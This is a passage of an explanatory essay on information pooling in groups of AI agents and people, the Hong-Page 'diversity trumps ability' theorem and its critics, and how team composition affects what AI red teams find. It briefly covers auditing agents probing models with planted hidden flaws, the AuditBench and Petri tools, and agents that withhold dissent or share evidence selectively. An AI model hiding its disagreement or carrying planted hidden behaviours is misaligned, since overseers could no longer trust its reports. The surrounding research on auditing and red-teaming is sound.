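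When every new model passes, the shared test results no longer settle whether a model is dangerous, and the verdict depends more on what individual experts noticed. One expert may find that a model plans a difficult procedure well, but assume that an attacker couldn't obtain the materials. Another may find that it is good at suggesting substitutes for materials, but assume that nobody could carry out the procedure. Neither expert would call the model dangerous based on their own notes alone.

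## Do teams of AI agents pool information any better?

When Li and colleagues split the facts of a decision among groups of AI agents, only 30.1% of the agents' final votes were correct, averaged over 15 models. Single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Self-interest and bad memory are two explanations for human failure to pool information, but they should matter much less for AI agents, which don't compete for promotion and can keep every fact they receive in view throughout a discussion.

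### HiddenBench

These results come from HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. Li and colleagues kept 57 of the tasks a language model generated for them, adapted five from published experiments on people and wrote three themselves. In one of these, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that West City and East Town offer more comfortable shelter. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

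The agents are not told that their information differs. They take turns writing a sentence or two, then vote. Before discussion, no model got more than 22% of its votes right. After discussion, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67%, while GPT-5-Nano's groups did not improve. Models that did well when given all the facts did not always do well in groups. The better models' agents pointed out what was new to them and asked for more, while the weaker models' agents agreed on a town before anyone mentioned the hidden facts.

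Li and colleagues also recruited 96 people online and put them in groups of four to work on three of the tasks. Each group had a 15-minute text chat. Members earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group chose correctly.

| Share of correct votes | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
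| GPT-4.1 agents, same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Average of 15 models, all 65 tasks | 8% to 22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |

Discussion closed just over half the gap for people and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1. This is only weak evidence that people pool information better than agents, because there were just 24 human groups and the result depends on the model. On what appear to be the same three tasks, groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents scored 89%, well above the people who had all the facts.

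### What goes wrong in the discussion

Li and colleagues then changed one feature of the discussion at a time, mostly using GPT-4.1 on the three tasks. Accuracy rose from 11% after five rounds of discussion to 23% after 15, then fell to 13% after 20. Telling the agents that they had different information raised accuracy to 37%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 47%, still well below the 73% they achieved with all the facts.

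Larger groups generally did worse. Accuracy after discussion was 51% in groups of three and 2% in groups of seven. Part of this drop is expected, because each extra agent has another fact that the group needs. If every agent has an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, a group of three will hear all of them 51% of the time and a group of seven 21% of the time. The measured drop was steeper, but groups of six beat groups of five. The researchers also used different tasks for different sizes, with only five tasks for each size above four.

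The most informative tests used 18 tasks and changed how information reached the group:

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two-stage exchange, then decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts disclosed at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

For the last row, the researchers attached everything each agent knew to its first message. Both models then did nearly as well as agents given all the facts, so their main problem on these tasks was sharing facts rather than reasoning about them. The summarising agent may have done little for GPT-4.1 because a summary can't include facts that no agent has mentioned.

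In the two-stage version, the agents made the choice themselves, and nobody told them that their information differed. In each of two rounds, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

This result is encouraging, but the tasks suit the method. In the evacuation task each agent has only eight facts, so an agent that names up to four has a good chance of including the one the other agents lack. A red-teaming agent may have hundreds of observations in its log, and two rounds of naming facts would leave most of them unshared.

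Assigned dissent had mixed effects, as it has had in human groups. When the researchers told one agent in four to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 and from zero to 28% for GPT-5-Mini, but fell from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An organiser would have to test the method on the particular model before relying on it.

Absolute scores also vary a lot between these tests, so comparisons within one test are much more reliable than comparisons between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 89% on three tasks, 17% on the 18 tasks and 55% on all 65.

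### Do agents use the facts once they have them?

Human groups often fail even after members have shared all their facts, because people tend to stick with a favourite they have already named. Agents seem to have less trouble changing course, but when the facts are shared may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues' agents saw everyone's facts before they began arguing, and people in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment also did much better when they got all the facts at once.

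Later work suggests that agents, too, can be slow to abandon a conclusion. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, ran HiddenBench with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. Groups that debated for two rounds chose correctly 69% of the time. When agents passed on only their own private facts, without arguing for an answer, groups succeeded 96% of the time, about the same as a single agent with all the facts and the same amount of computation (94%). When agents could see everyone's facts along with one another's comments, accuracy was 88%, and in some cases the comments misled even an agent that had every fact. The debaters' messages contained conclusions drawn from partial information, which other agents adopted instead of asking for the underlying facts.

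Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical account of when a group can recover from a wrong majority. They compared what each agent told its group with the answer it gave to a separate query that no other agent would see. Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. Let c be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and a the chance that it then gives that answer in private too. Let γ be the net rate at which agents who do speak up help correct the group. The correct minority grows if

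(1 − c)γ > c × a

or, rearranged, if c is below γ / (γ + a). With γ at 0.6 and a at 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Across nine models, groups generally gained less from discussion the further they were above this threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced the withholding. But forcing agents to state their disagreement noticeably increased the gain for only one of the four models tested, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave much the same answers in public and in private.

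Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, hid their disagreement less often but were more likely to adopt the majority's answer. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive facts. The format may have exaggerated this difference, because each message could include at most one private clue, so agents had to choose which to send. Even so, the selective sharing resembles the human tendency to favour facts that support one's first choice, and the difference suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily share more.

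### Managing the discussion

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by adding a controller, a program that decides who should speak next and about what. After each message, every agent rates how likely each answer is. The controller combines these ratings with an estimate of whether the last message added anything new, then makes one of four requests. It can ask the agent whose view differs most from the group's to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement, or it can ask the agent that has spoken least to offer a new fact or contribute to the discussion.

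On HiddenBench, groups of agents taking turns in a fixed order averaged 26% across 12 models, while groups with the best controller averaged 83%. Single agents with all the facts averaged 70%. The best controller was a set of fixed rules, which slightly outperformed a language model doing the same job. Scores fell most when the controller no longer asked quiet members to contribute. This finding is useful for a red team because a chair can see who has said little without knowing what that person has found.

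The researchers also added a statistical check to screen out poor requests. Its guarantee covers only the next step of the discussion, as scored by their own formula, not the final answer. Without this check, the fixed rules averaged 82% on the same models, so the check added little to accuracy.

Gains were smaller on a second set of tasks, about planning group travel. Ordinary discussion reached 50% and the best controller 67%. Single agents given all the facts reached only 37%, so having every fact at once is evidently not always enough.

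Agents can also learn to share information. He and colleagues trained smaller Qwen models mainly on their own opening messages, keeping only those that included all the sender's private facts. The trained groups did better on new tasks, including HiddenBench. In one version, agents working alone were no more accurate than before, which suggests the training improved how they worked together.

### Newer models and messier information

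Li and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but the problem has persisted in some newer ones. Babu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, scored 95% on HiddenBench when given all the facts but 43% in fixed-order discussion. It solved every task with the rule-based controller. No HiddenBench results appear to be available for GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable models.

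*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on decisions built from contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical papers and software. The success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the decisive facts were divided among several agents than when one agent had them all. It fell by a further 19.9 points when the agents had to find those facts in longer documents. A red team faces both difficulties, because its agents hold different facts and have to find the important ones in unmarked logs.

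More sharing did not always help. In one test on tax cases, agents without decisive facts were given documents to read, and the messages they then sent reduced the group's success rate to about 21%. Deleting those messages restored it to 69%. The experiment doesn't show whether the messages were misleading or just too long. In either case, reports from testers who found nothing could cause a red team to overlook a report from one who found something.

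Results from He and colleagues suggest dividing up the reading. They gave four agents a collection of documents too large for any one of them to read. Left to organise themselves, the agents opened many of the same documents and scored 20%. When the researchers had three agents read separate parts and a fourth combine their findings, the team scored 93%.

What agents pass on matters too. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent who knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another who knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent will correctly put the chance of a match at 50%. Exchanging these estimates won't tell them whether the connectors match, but exchanging the connector types will. In a similar test with 60 orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the specifications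 gave 60. A red team that collects only severity ratings risks losing information in the same way. All four testers on the bank team could honestly rate their own observation as harmless, and averaging their ratings would not reveal the attack.

A correct decision doesn't guarantee a good report either. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in each group false evidence about a patient or a disaster. The groups answered the question correctly 64.7% of the time, but their shared records scored only 43.1% for keeping the true facts and leaving out the false ones. Even with no false evidence, dividing the facts among agents lowered the record's score by about a third, while the accuracy of the answers fell by only 7% to 12%. A red team could therefore decide correctly whether to release a model and still give its developer a poor account of what the members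 knew.

### Agents that are actually red teaming

Nobody appears to have tested how well AI agents pool what they know while red teaming. The closest studies merge the results of agents that work separately, like the nominal groups in software inspection research. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigates a model in which researchers have planted a hidden flaw. One agent alone solved the problem 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The extra attempts alone could explain this gain, since four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once 43% of the time.

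In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models separately looked for errors in the tests that researchers use to evaluate AI agents. The best model found 13 of 24 known problems, and the five models' combined findings included 20. In *Co-RedTeam* (2026), agents worked together to look for weaknesses in ordinary software. They did worse without a long-term memory of earlier work, which is evidence that reusing experience helps, but it doesn't show whether agents keep findings from one another.

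Researchers could run the missing experiment with AuditBench, a set of 56 models that Anthropic has released with hidden behaviours planted in them. They could divide the evidence about one model among several agents and check whether the agents put it together.

The result would matter for Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that runs many auditing agents in parallel. A language model scores each transcript so that researchers can find the most worrying ones. The agents can't withhold anything, because Petri keeps every transcript. But if four agents each saw a different one of the bank assistant's four habits, each transcript would probably get a low score, and researchers would have little reason to read the four together.

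## Does diversity beat ability?

Suppose an organisation tests 1,000 capable applicants for 20 places. It could hire the 20 highest scorers or pick 20 at random. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, set out conditions under which the random 20 would do better on a hard problem. Hong and Page argued that the top scorers tend to approach a problem in the same way, so they get stuck in the same places. Their slogan, "diversity trumps ability", has since spread to hiring advice, university policy and arguments for democracy.

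They mean functional diversity, the differences in the methods and knowledge people bring to a problem. They think this is plausibly linked to demographic diversity, such as differences in gender or ethnicity, but their result doesn't depend on that link.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes a finite set of possible solutions, X, and a function V that gives each solution a value between 0 and 1. Exactly one solution, x*, has the value 1. Each problem solver, or agent, is a rule φ that maps a starting solution x to the solution φ(x) where the agent's search gets stuck. An agent's ability is the average value of the solutions where it gets stuck, over all starting points.

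Hong and Page make these assumptions:

- No agent makes a solution worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and an agent that is stuck stays stuck, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- Every agent fails somewhere. For each φ there is a starting point x with φ(x) ≠ x*.
- For every solution x other than x*, some agent can move on from it, so φ(x) ≠ x for at least one φ. Hong and Page call this the diversity assumption.
- One agent has higher ability than all the others.
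- A group stops only where every member is stuck. Members can achieve this by taking turns, with each one starting where the last one stopped.

The theorem concerns agents drawn at random from the full set, where every agent has some chance of being drawn and the same agent can be drawn more than once. With probability one, there are numbers N1 and N, with N larger than N1, for which N1 randomly drawn agents do better together than the N1 best agents out of N randomly drawn ones.

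These assumptions can't all hold for a choice between two options, such as releasing a model or holding it back. If there is only one wrong option, an agent that can move on from it must move to the right one. That agent never fails, which contradicts the second assumption. The theorem therefore fits a search through many possible attacks better than it fits a decision about release.

### An example with four solutions

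Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets all the conditions. It is easier to follow if the four solutions are drafts of an attack on a chatbot and the three agents are testers who revise whatever draft they receive:

| Draft received | Value | Tester 1 returns | Tester 2 returns | Tester 3 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
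| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Tester 1 is the best, with an average of 0.75 across the four starting drafts. The other two average 0.69. Tester 1 can't improve draft b, but Tester 2 can. If they start with draft a, Tester 1 turns it into b, Tester 2 turns b into c, and Tester 1 turns c into d. Together they reach the best draft from any starting point.

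Two copies of Tester 1 would get stuck at b just as one does, so their average stays at 0.75. The two weaker testers average 0.81 as a pair because they can turn both a and b into c.

Suppose an organiser draws ten testers at random, with each of the three equally likely on every draw. There is a 97% chance that the ten include both Tester 1 and Tester 2, in which case they always reach d. If the organiser instead draws a hundred and keeps the ten best, those ten will almost certainly all be copies of Tester 1, with an average of 0.75.

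The result depends on those copies. Suppose there is only one of each tester and the organiser can hire two. Hiring Tester 1 and choosing randomly between the other two, who are tied, gives an expected average of 0.88. Picking two of the three at random gives 0.85. Selecting by ability now does slightly better than selecting at random, although the testers differ from each other exactly as before.

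### How the proof works

The first half of the proof shows that a large random group almost certainly finds the best solution. Let m be the probability of drawing the least likely agent. Some agent can move on from any given wrong solution, so the chance that a randomly drawn agent is stuck there is at most 1 − m. The chance that n agents are all stuck there is at most (1 − m)^n. Adding up over all the wrong solutions, the chance that the group can get stuck anywhere short of x* is at most

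(|X| − 1) × (1 − m)^n

where |X| is the number of solutions. This shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the example with ten testers, the limit is 3 × (2/3)^10, or about 5%, and the actual chance is 3.5%.

In a large enough random pool, the best agent will appear at least N1 times, so the best N1 members are all copies of that agent and get stuck wherever it does. Since no agent always finds x*, this group sometimes fails, while the random group almost never does.

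Hong and Page note that the best performers are identical only because they kept the set of solutions finite to simplify the proof. In a more general version, the best performers are similar but not necessarily identical.

### The simulation

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, in which no agent appears twice in the top group. They arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has three different step sizes between 1 and 12, which it uses in a fixed order. An agent with steps of 1, 4 and 11 first looks one place ahead and moves there if the value is higher. From its current position, it then looks four places ahead, then eleven, then one again, and it stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents.

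The researchers scored every agent by its average result over all 2,000 starting points. They then compared the ten best agents with ten random ones. The members of each group took turns until nobody could improve on the group's position. Averaged over 50 trials, the results were:

| Group size and largest step | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
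| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

The random groups won by one to three points. Their lead was smallest with 20 agents, because the 20 best agents differ from one another more than the ten best do. It was largest when Hong and Page allowed longer steps, which gave them 6,840 agents to draw from.

The agents differed very little in ability. In one representative run, the best scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, whereas a random point is worth 50 on average. Working alone, the ten best agents averaged 87.1 and the ten random agents 85.6. Diversity had to make up for a shortfall of only 1.5 points, so the simulation is not evidence that a varied group of novices would beat a group of experts.

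Hong and Page acknowledge that their model leaves out communication and learning. Each agent starts exactly where the previous one stopped, so every member gets the full benefit of what the others have found. Real teams may not share their findings so completely, and Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams of specialists from different fields share less information than teams of similar people. A diverse red team could therefore lose some of its advantage.

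### Thompson's critique

The best-known attack on the result is *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), in which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the proof, the simulation and the application.

She objects that the proof fails when two solutions have the same value. In her counterexample, two solutions tie for second place. One agent can move from one to the other, and another agent can move back, so the diversity assumption holds as written. But no agent can get from either to the best solution, and the whole group does no better than its best member. Assuming that no two solutions have equal values repairs the theorem.

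Thompson argued that the repaired theorem is trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that each agent sometimes fails alone but that all the agents together never fail. If the random group is large enough to include every agent, and the "best" group consists of copies of one agent, the random group has to win. The four-draft example shows that this account of the proof is accurate. Thompson's objection is that the theorem adds little to its assumptions, but the theorem could still be a useful way to make an idea precise.

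Thompson thought the theorem's application did the most harm. In his 2007 book *The Difference*, Page suggested that an employer choosing 200 people from thousands of smart candidates should keep the theorem in mind and seek out difference. Thompson replied that the theorem has nothing to do with hiring, because the group size N1 and the pool size N will generally be much larger than the number of distinct agents. She illustrated this with six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand rolls will produce well over fifty copies of the best agent, so the best fifty are all the same. An employer can't choose fifty people from six applicants or hire the same person fifty times.

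This objection is weaker for AI red teams, since a developer can run fifty copies of its best attacking agent. But the theorem also requires that fifty copies do no better than one, and a language model's output varies from run to run. Copies of the same model may well share blind spots, but they don't always get stuck in the same places. The auditing agent described earlier did much better when researchers combined many runs.

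Thompson reproduced the simulation's results but pointed out that the theorem doesn't explain them, because the simulation breaks the diversity assumption. An agent at the second-highest point on the ring can improve only by stepping straight to the highest. Steps are at most 20 places long, so the highest point has to be one of the next 20 places, which has about a 1% chance of happening. In the other 99% of cases, every agent gets stuck at the second-highest point.

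Thompson also disputed that diversity caused the random groups' success. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two agents by comparing their steps position by position. She built groups that were as diverse as possible on this measure, and each did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She thought the simulation was an example of how adding randomness can improve an algorithm, which computer scientists have long known. She also noted that one could label the same measure "hostility" and conclude that employers should hire people who dislike one another.

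### The replies from Page and Kuehn

Page's full reply appears at the end of *Mathematicians refute oft-cited 'diversity trumps ability' study*, an article in The College Fix, an American news site about universities. He accepted that the published proof had left out the assumption about ties, but considered this a technicality because two random values have zero probability of being exactly equal and social scientists conventionally ignore such cases. This seems a fair answer for the random values in his simulation, but it works less well when people score solutions on a coarse scale. If a red team rates attacks from 1 to 5, many will tie.

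Page defended the simulation by saying it was meant to go beyond the theorem. A proof that the random group always wins under strict conditions suggests that it will usually win under somewhat looser ones, and he and Hong ran the simulation to check. On this view, Thompson was right that the theorem doesn't cover the simulation, but that isn't a flaw.

Page claimed much less for the application than he had in 2007, when he wrote that the result was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". His reply, "Ability Can Trump Diversity (It also may not)", says that one can construct any number of conditions under which either ability or diversity wins. He still valued the model for treating people as collections of tools, whose usefulness depends on the problem and on their colleagues' tools. That is a sensible way to think about a red team, but it doesn't tell an organiser whom to choose.

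Daniel Kuehn defended the application in 2017. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) credits him with showing that, apart from the problem with ties, Thompson's criticisms do little to undermine the way political theorists use the result. A lot depends on how they use it. Some scholars cite the simulation only to show that the best group need not consist of the best individuals, which a single example is enough to establish. Others draw much stronger conclusions. Grim and colleagues quote the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who took Hong and Page to have shown that diverse groups of non-experts solve many problems better than experts do.

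### Diversity or randomness?

In 2019 Daniel Singer answered Thompson's claim that randomness explains the simulation's results. According to Grim and colleagues' summary of his paper, he showed that the most diverse groups, by some measures of diversity, clearly outperform random ones, which should not happen if randomness were what mattered.

Grim and colleagues, including Singer, found the same in their own tests. They chose groups whose members together used as many of the available step sizes as possible, and these groups significantly outperformed random ones. A group with more step sizes has more ways to leave a point where it would otherwise get stuck.

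Hong and Page's measure doesn't track this well. It counts an agent with the steps 5, 6, 9 and an agent with the steps 9, 5, 6 as completely different, because no number is in the same position, although both can make exactly the same moves. Ten agents can all be completely different on this measure and still use only ten of the 20 step sizes, whereas ten random agents use about 16 on average.

The example groups in Thompson's critique fit Singer's argument. Together, the ten best agents in her run used only ten of the 20 step sizes, and three of those agents had the same steps (6, 10 and 17) in different orders. The ten random agents used 19. The two groups look much closer on Hong and Page's measure, with total scores of 120 and 131 out of a possible 135. Thompson was therefore right that this measure doesn't explain the random groups' success, but the groups did differ greatly in the range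 of step sizes available to them.

This dispute is about how to interpret the simulation and doesn't affect the proof. It does suggest that an organiser should look at the range of methods across the whole team, since two testers with different backgrounds may still try the same attacks.

### Are the best performers experts?

Grim and colleagues accept the simulation's result. When they repeated the simulation with groups of nine, the random agents averaged 94.8 and the best agents 92.5, and the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 rings. But they object to treating the best performers as experts.

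On a ring of random values, an agent can't use the value of one point to predict the next, so an agent whose steps happen to suit one ring has no advantage on another. In one run, all nine of the best agents used steps of 4 and 12, but none of the best agents on the next two rings used either. The best agents were lucky, whereas people normally expect an expert to do well on new problems of the same kind.

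To model expertise, Grim and colleagues smoothed the rings by setting random values only at intervals and drawing straight lines between them, so that nearby points had similar values. Some step sizes then worked well across different rings. A step of 1 helped an agent climb to the top of the nearest slope, and a step of 12 helped it jump across a valley to another slope. With steps of up to 12, the best agents outperformed the random ones when the average interval exceeded about four points.

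At an average interval of six points, the best groups scored only slightly higher than the random groups (0.760 against 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1). With an average interval of eight points, random groups won again once agents could use steps of up to 24. As a rough rule, random groups won whenever the largest step was at least three times the average interval. Larger groups also favoured the random agents, and smaller groups favoured the best ones. Groups that mixed random agents with the best ones did better than either in many respects.

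How the group worked together also mattered, although Hong and Page had reported that it didn't seem to. Grim and colleagues tested groups whose members took turns and groups that used a "tournament", in which all the members start from the same point at once and the group adopts the best result. The tournament removed much of the best agents' advantage on smoother rings. A red team works similarly if everyone can see the most successful attack so far and tries to improve on it separately.

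These results confirm the original simulation and do not challenge the proof, but they weaken the general claim that diversity beats ability. In *Diversity and Democracy* (2018), Holman, Berger and colleagues make a related case against using the original result to argue for democracy over rule by experts.

It is unclear whether red teaming is more like a random ring or a smooth one. In code inspections at Lucent, the results depended a lot on which reviewers took part, which suggests that skill at finding faults carries over from one program to the next. A developer could check whether its own testers who find the most failures in one model also find the most in another. If they don't, scores on one model are a poor basis for hiring testers.

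But such a check covers only part of what the organiser would need to know. In *Comments on “Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes”*, a response to an earlier presentation of this work, Mayo-Wilson imagines someone choosing explorers for the American West in the late 18th century. The organiser should send varied specialists if the country is rugged and the best mapmakers if it is gentle, but nobody knows the terrain until the explorers have been there. The organiser also doesn't know how many methods of exploring exist, and people with similar training may use only a small part of the range that a modeller would assume.

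Mayo-Wilson also points out that in all these models, adding a member can never make a group worse. In practice it can, as in the tax-case test, where groups did worse when AI agents without decisive facts sent them messages.

### Romaniega and the missing assumptions

Romaniega's critique, revised in 2025, attacks both the proof and the application, as Thompson's does. He thinks the replies to Thompson concentrated too much on the simulation. He lists ten assumptions behind the theorem, including some that Hong and Page left implicit, and gives counterexamples in which removing one of them makes the result fail. He concludes that the theorem requires somebody who is more able at exactly the point where the others get stuck, rather than diversity itself.

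The four-draft example illustrates his point. Testers 2 and 3 have the same average and both work differently from Tester 1, but only Tester 2 adds anything to what Tester 1 can do, because only Tester 2 can improve draft b. A defender of Hong and Page could answer that this is what they mean by diversity, since that is their name for the assumption. The dispute would then be partly over a word, but an organiser who hires for difference in general could easily end up with Tester 3.

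One of the listed assumptions is that all the agents agree on the value of every solution, but red teamers often disagree. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, reviewers who read the same conversations frequently disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. A group can't pass the better of two attacks on to the next member if its members can't agree which one is better. The assumptions also imply that a large enough random group will always end up unanimous and correct, which Romaniega considers unrealistic.

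He then proves a theorem of the same form but with the opposite conclusion, that ability trumps diversity, using assumptions he thinks are more realistic, such as a ban on copies. This shows how much the conclusion depends on the starting assumptions. Neither theorem can establish whether ability or diversity generally wins, and Page had already conceded that sufficient conditions exist for both results.

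Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the ring model and a related one, and judged both inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but argue that these models give no reliable evidence about whether or when it does.

### A model without copies

Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), avoid the copies by modelling skills directly. Their model has a fixed list of skills, and a person's strength in a skill is their chance of making progress by using it. Only some of the skills work on each problem, and the fewer that work, the harder the problem is. A team succeeds if anyone makes progress with any skill that works.

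Suppose there are 20 skills and a team of two people, each with two skills. The model gives these chances of success:

| Team | Only one of the 20 skills works | All 20 skills work |
|---|---|---|
| Same two skills, 50% strength | 7.5% | 94% |
| Different skills, 50% strength | 10.0% | 94% |
| Same two skills, 70% strength | 9.1% | 99% |
| Different skills, 40% strength | 8.0% | 87% |

With strength held at 50%, the team with different skills does better than the team with shared skills on the hard problem and equally well on the easy one. At 40% strength, the team with different skills still beats the team with shared skills at 50% on the hard problem, but it does worse on the easy one. Geller and Misiurewicz conclude that both ability and diversity matter, and that each can to some extent make up for a lack of the other.

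They also adapt the model to defence, where a team has to stop every line of attack instead of finding one that works. Diversity then matters even more. Suppose two defenders can each stop ten of 20 kinds of attack 70% of the time, and an attacker uses two kinds at once. The defenders have a 20% chance of stopping both if they cover the same ten kinds, and a 49% chance if they cover different ones. A red team is in a similar position when it is supposed to find every way in, rather than the single one a criminal needs.

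The model assumes that members succeed or fail independently, and that the team succeeds whenever either member does. It therefore doesn't account for findings that a member makes but doesn't report.

### The diversity prediction theorem

The simulation study *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) notes that earlier research pointed in different directions for different tasks. Diversity mattered more than ability when people estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more on difficult technical or mathematical problems. Hong and Page have a separate result about estimates, called the diversity prediction theorem, which people often cite alongside the first. For any set of estimates of a true value,

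squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance between the individual estimates and the group's average.

Suppose three testers rate the severity of a failure at 2, 5 and 8, and its true severity is 7. Their average is 5, so the group's squared error is (5 − 7)², or 4. The individual squared errors are 25, 4 and 1, which average 10. The estimates are 3, 0 and 3 away from the group's average, so their variance is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3, or 6. Subtracting the variance from the average individual error gives 10 − 6 = 4, which equals the group's squared error, consistent with the theorem.

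The equation is always true, and it means that the squared error of the group's average can't be larger than the average squared error of its members. But a larger variance doesn't necessarily make the group more accurate, because changing an estimate usually changes the individual errors too. If the first tester learns more about the failure and raises their rating from 2 to 5, the ratings become 5, 5 and 8. The ratings are now less diverse, with a variance of 2 instead of 6, but the group's squared error also falls from 4 to 1. This happens because the average individual squared error drops from 10 to 3.

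Romaniega stresses that ability and diversity play unequal parts in the equation. If every individual is exactly right, the group must be right too, and the variance is zero. No amount of variance guarantees that the group is right, since three very different ratings can all be too low. The theorem also doesn't show that the group is more accurate than its best member. In the original example, the third tester had a squared error of 1, while the group had a squared error of 4.

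On a red team, the theorem could apply to severity ratings if each failure has a true severity that the ratings estimate. It doesn't apply to the search for failures, because one tester's success is enough and there are no estimates to average.

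## Does the mix of testers change what a red team finds?

Because one tester's success is enough to find a failure, the effect of a team's composition is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose tester i finds failure j with probability p_ij, and testers succeed or fail independently. By the same reasoning as in Stasser and Titus's formula for whether a fact comes up, a team of n testers finds it with probability

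1 − (1 − p_1j) × (1 − p_2j) × … × (1 − p_nj)

Adding up these probabilities over all the failures gives the expected number found. Hong and Page's problem solvers build on one another's solutions, but testers in this model only have to look in different places, which is closer to how most red teams work. Two testers of the same type can also do better than one, because each may find something the other missed by chance.

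### An engineer and a debt adviser

Suppose the bank's assistant has two failures. It sometimes reveals another customer's balance, and it sometimes recommends a loan to a customer who can't repay it. A security engineer has a 0.6 chance of finding the leak and a 0.1 chance of finding the bad advice. For a debt adviser, the chances are 0.2 and 0.4. The engineer is the better tester on average, with a mean chance of 0.35 per failure compared with the adviser's 0.30.

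| Pair | Chance of finding the leak | Chance of finding the bad advice | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 0.84 | 0.19 | 1.03 |
| Two advisers | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| An engineer and an adviser | 0.68 | 0.46 | 1.14 |
| An engineer and a less skilled adviser | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

One engineer finds 0.7 failures on average. Adding a second engineer raises that by only 0.33, mostly because both tend to find the leak, while adding an adviser instead raises it by 0.44.

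The less skilled adviser in the last row has a 0.2 chance of finding each failure. Pairing this adviser with an engineer does worse than using two engineers, because the adviser's lower ability outweighs the benefit of having a different kind of tester. An adviser with a 0.2 chance of finding the leak is a better choice than a second engineer only if their chance of finding the bad advice is above about 0.28.

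Team size can reverse the result. Ten engineers would find 1.65 failures on average, whereas five engineers and five of the less skilled advisers would find 1.80. Even ten of the less skilled advisers would average 1.79. A team of ten engineers will almost certainly find the leak, but each engineer has only a one in ten chance of noticing the bad advice. An organiser who ranks testers by their individual scores would therefore choose a poor team of ten, even though the same method works for a team of two.

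These figures assume that testers report everything they find. The mixed pair depends more on full reporting, because 86% of its expected findings would come from only one tester, compared with 64% for the two engineers. If each tester independently reports less than about 48% of what they find, the two engineers deliver more findings to the developer than the mixed pair, though at 40% the difference is still slight.

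### Methods that miss different faults

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, studied the same problem by looking at what each method misses. If two people search separately, one using method A and the other method B, the share of faults that both miss is

average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B + covariance

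The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. On average, the engineer misses 65% of the bank assistant's failures and the adviser misses 70%. The product of these rates is 45.5%, but together the two testers miss only 43%, because the covariance is −2.5 percentage points. Two engineers miss 48.5%, about 6 points more than the product of their miss rates (about 42%), because a failure that one engineer misses is likely to be hard for the other too.

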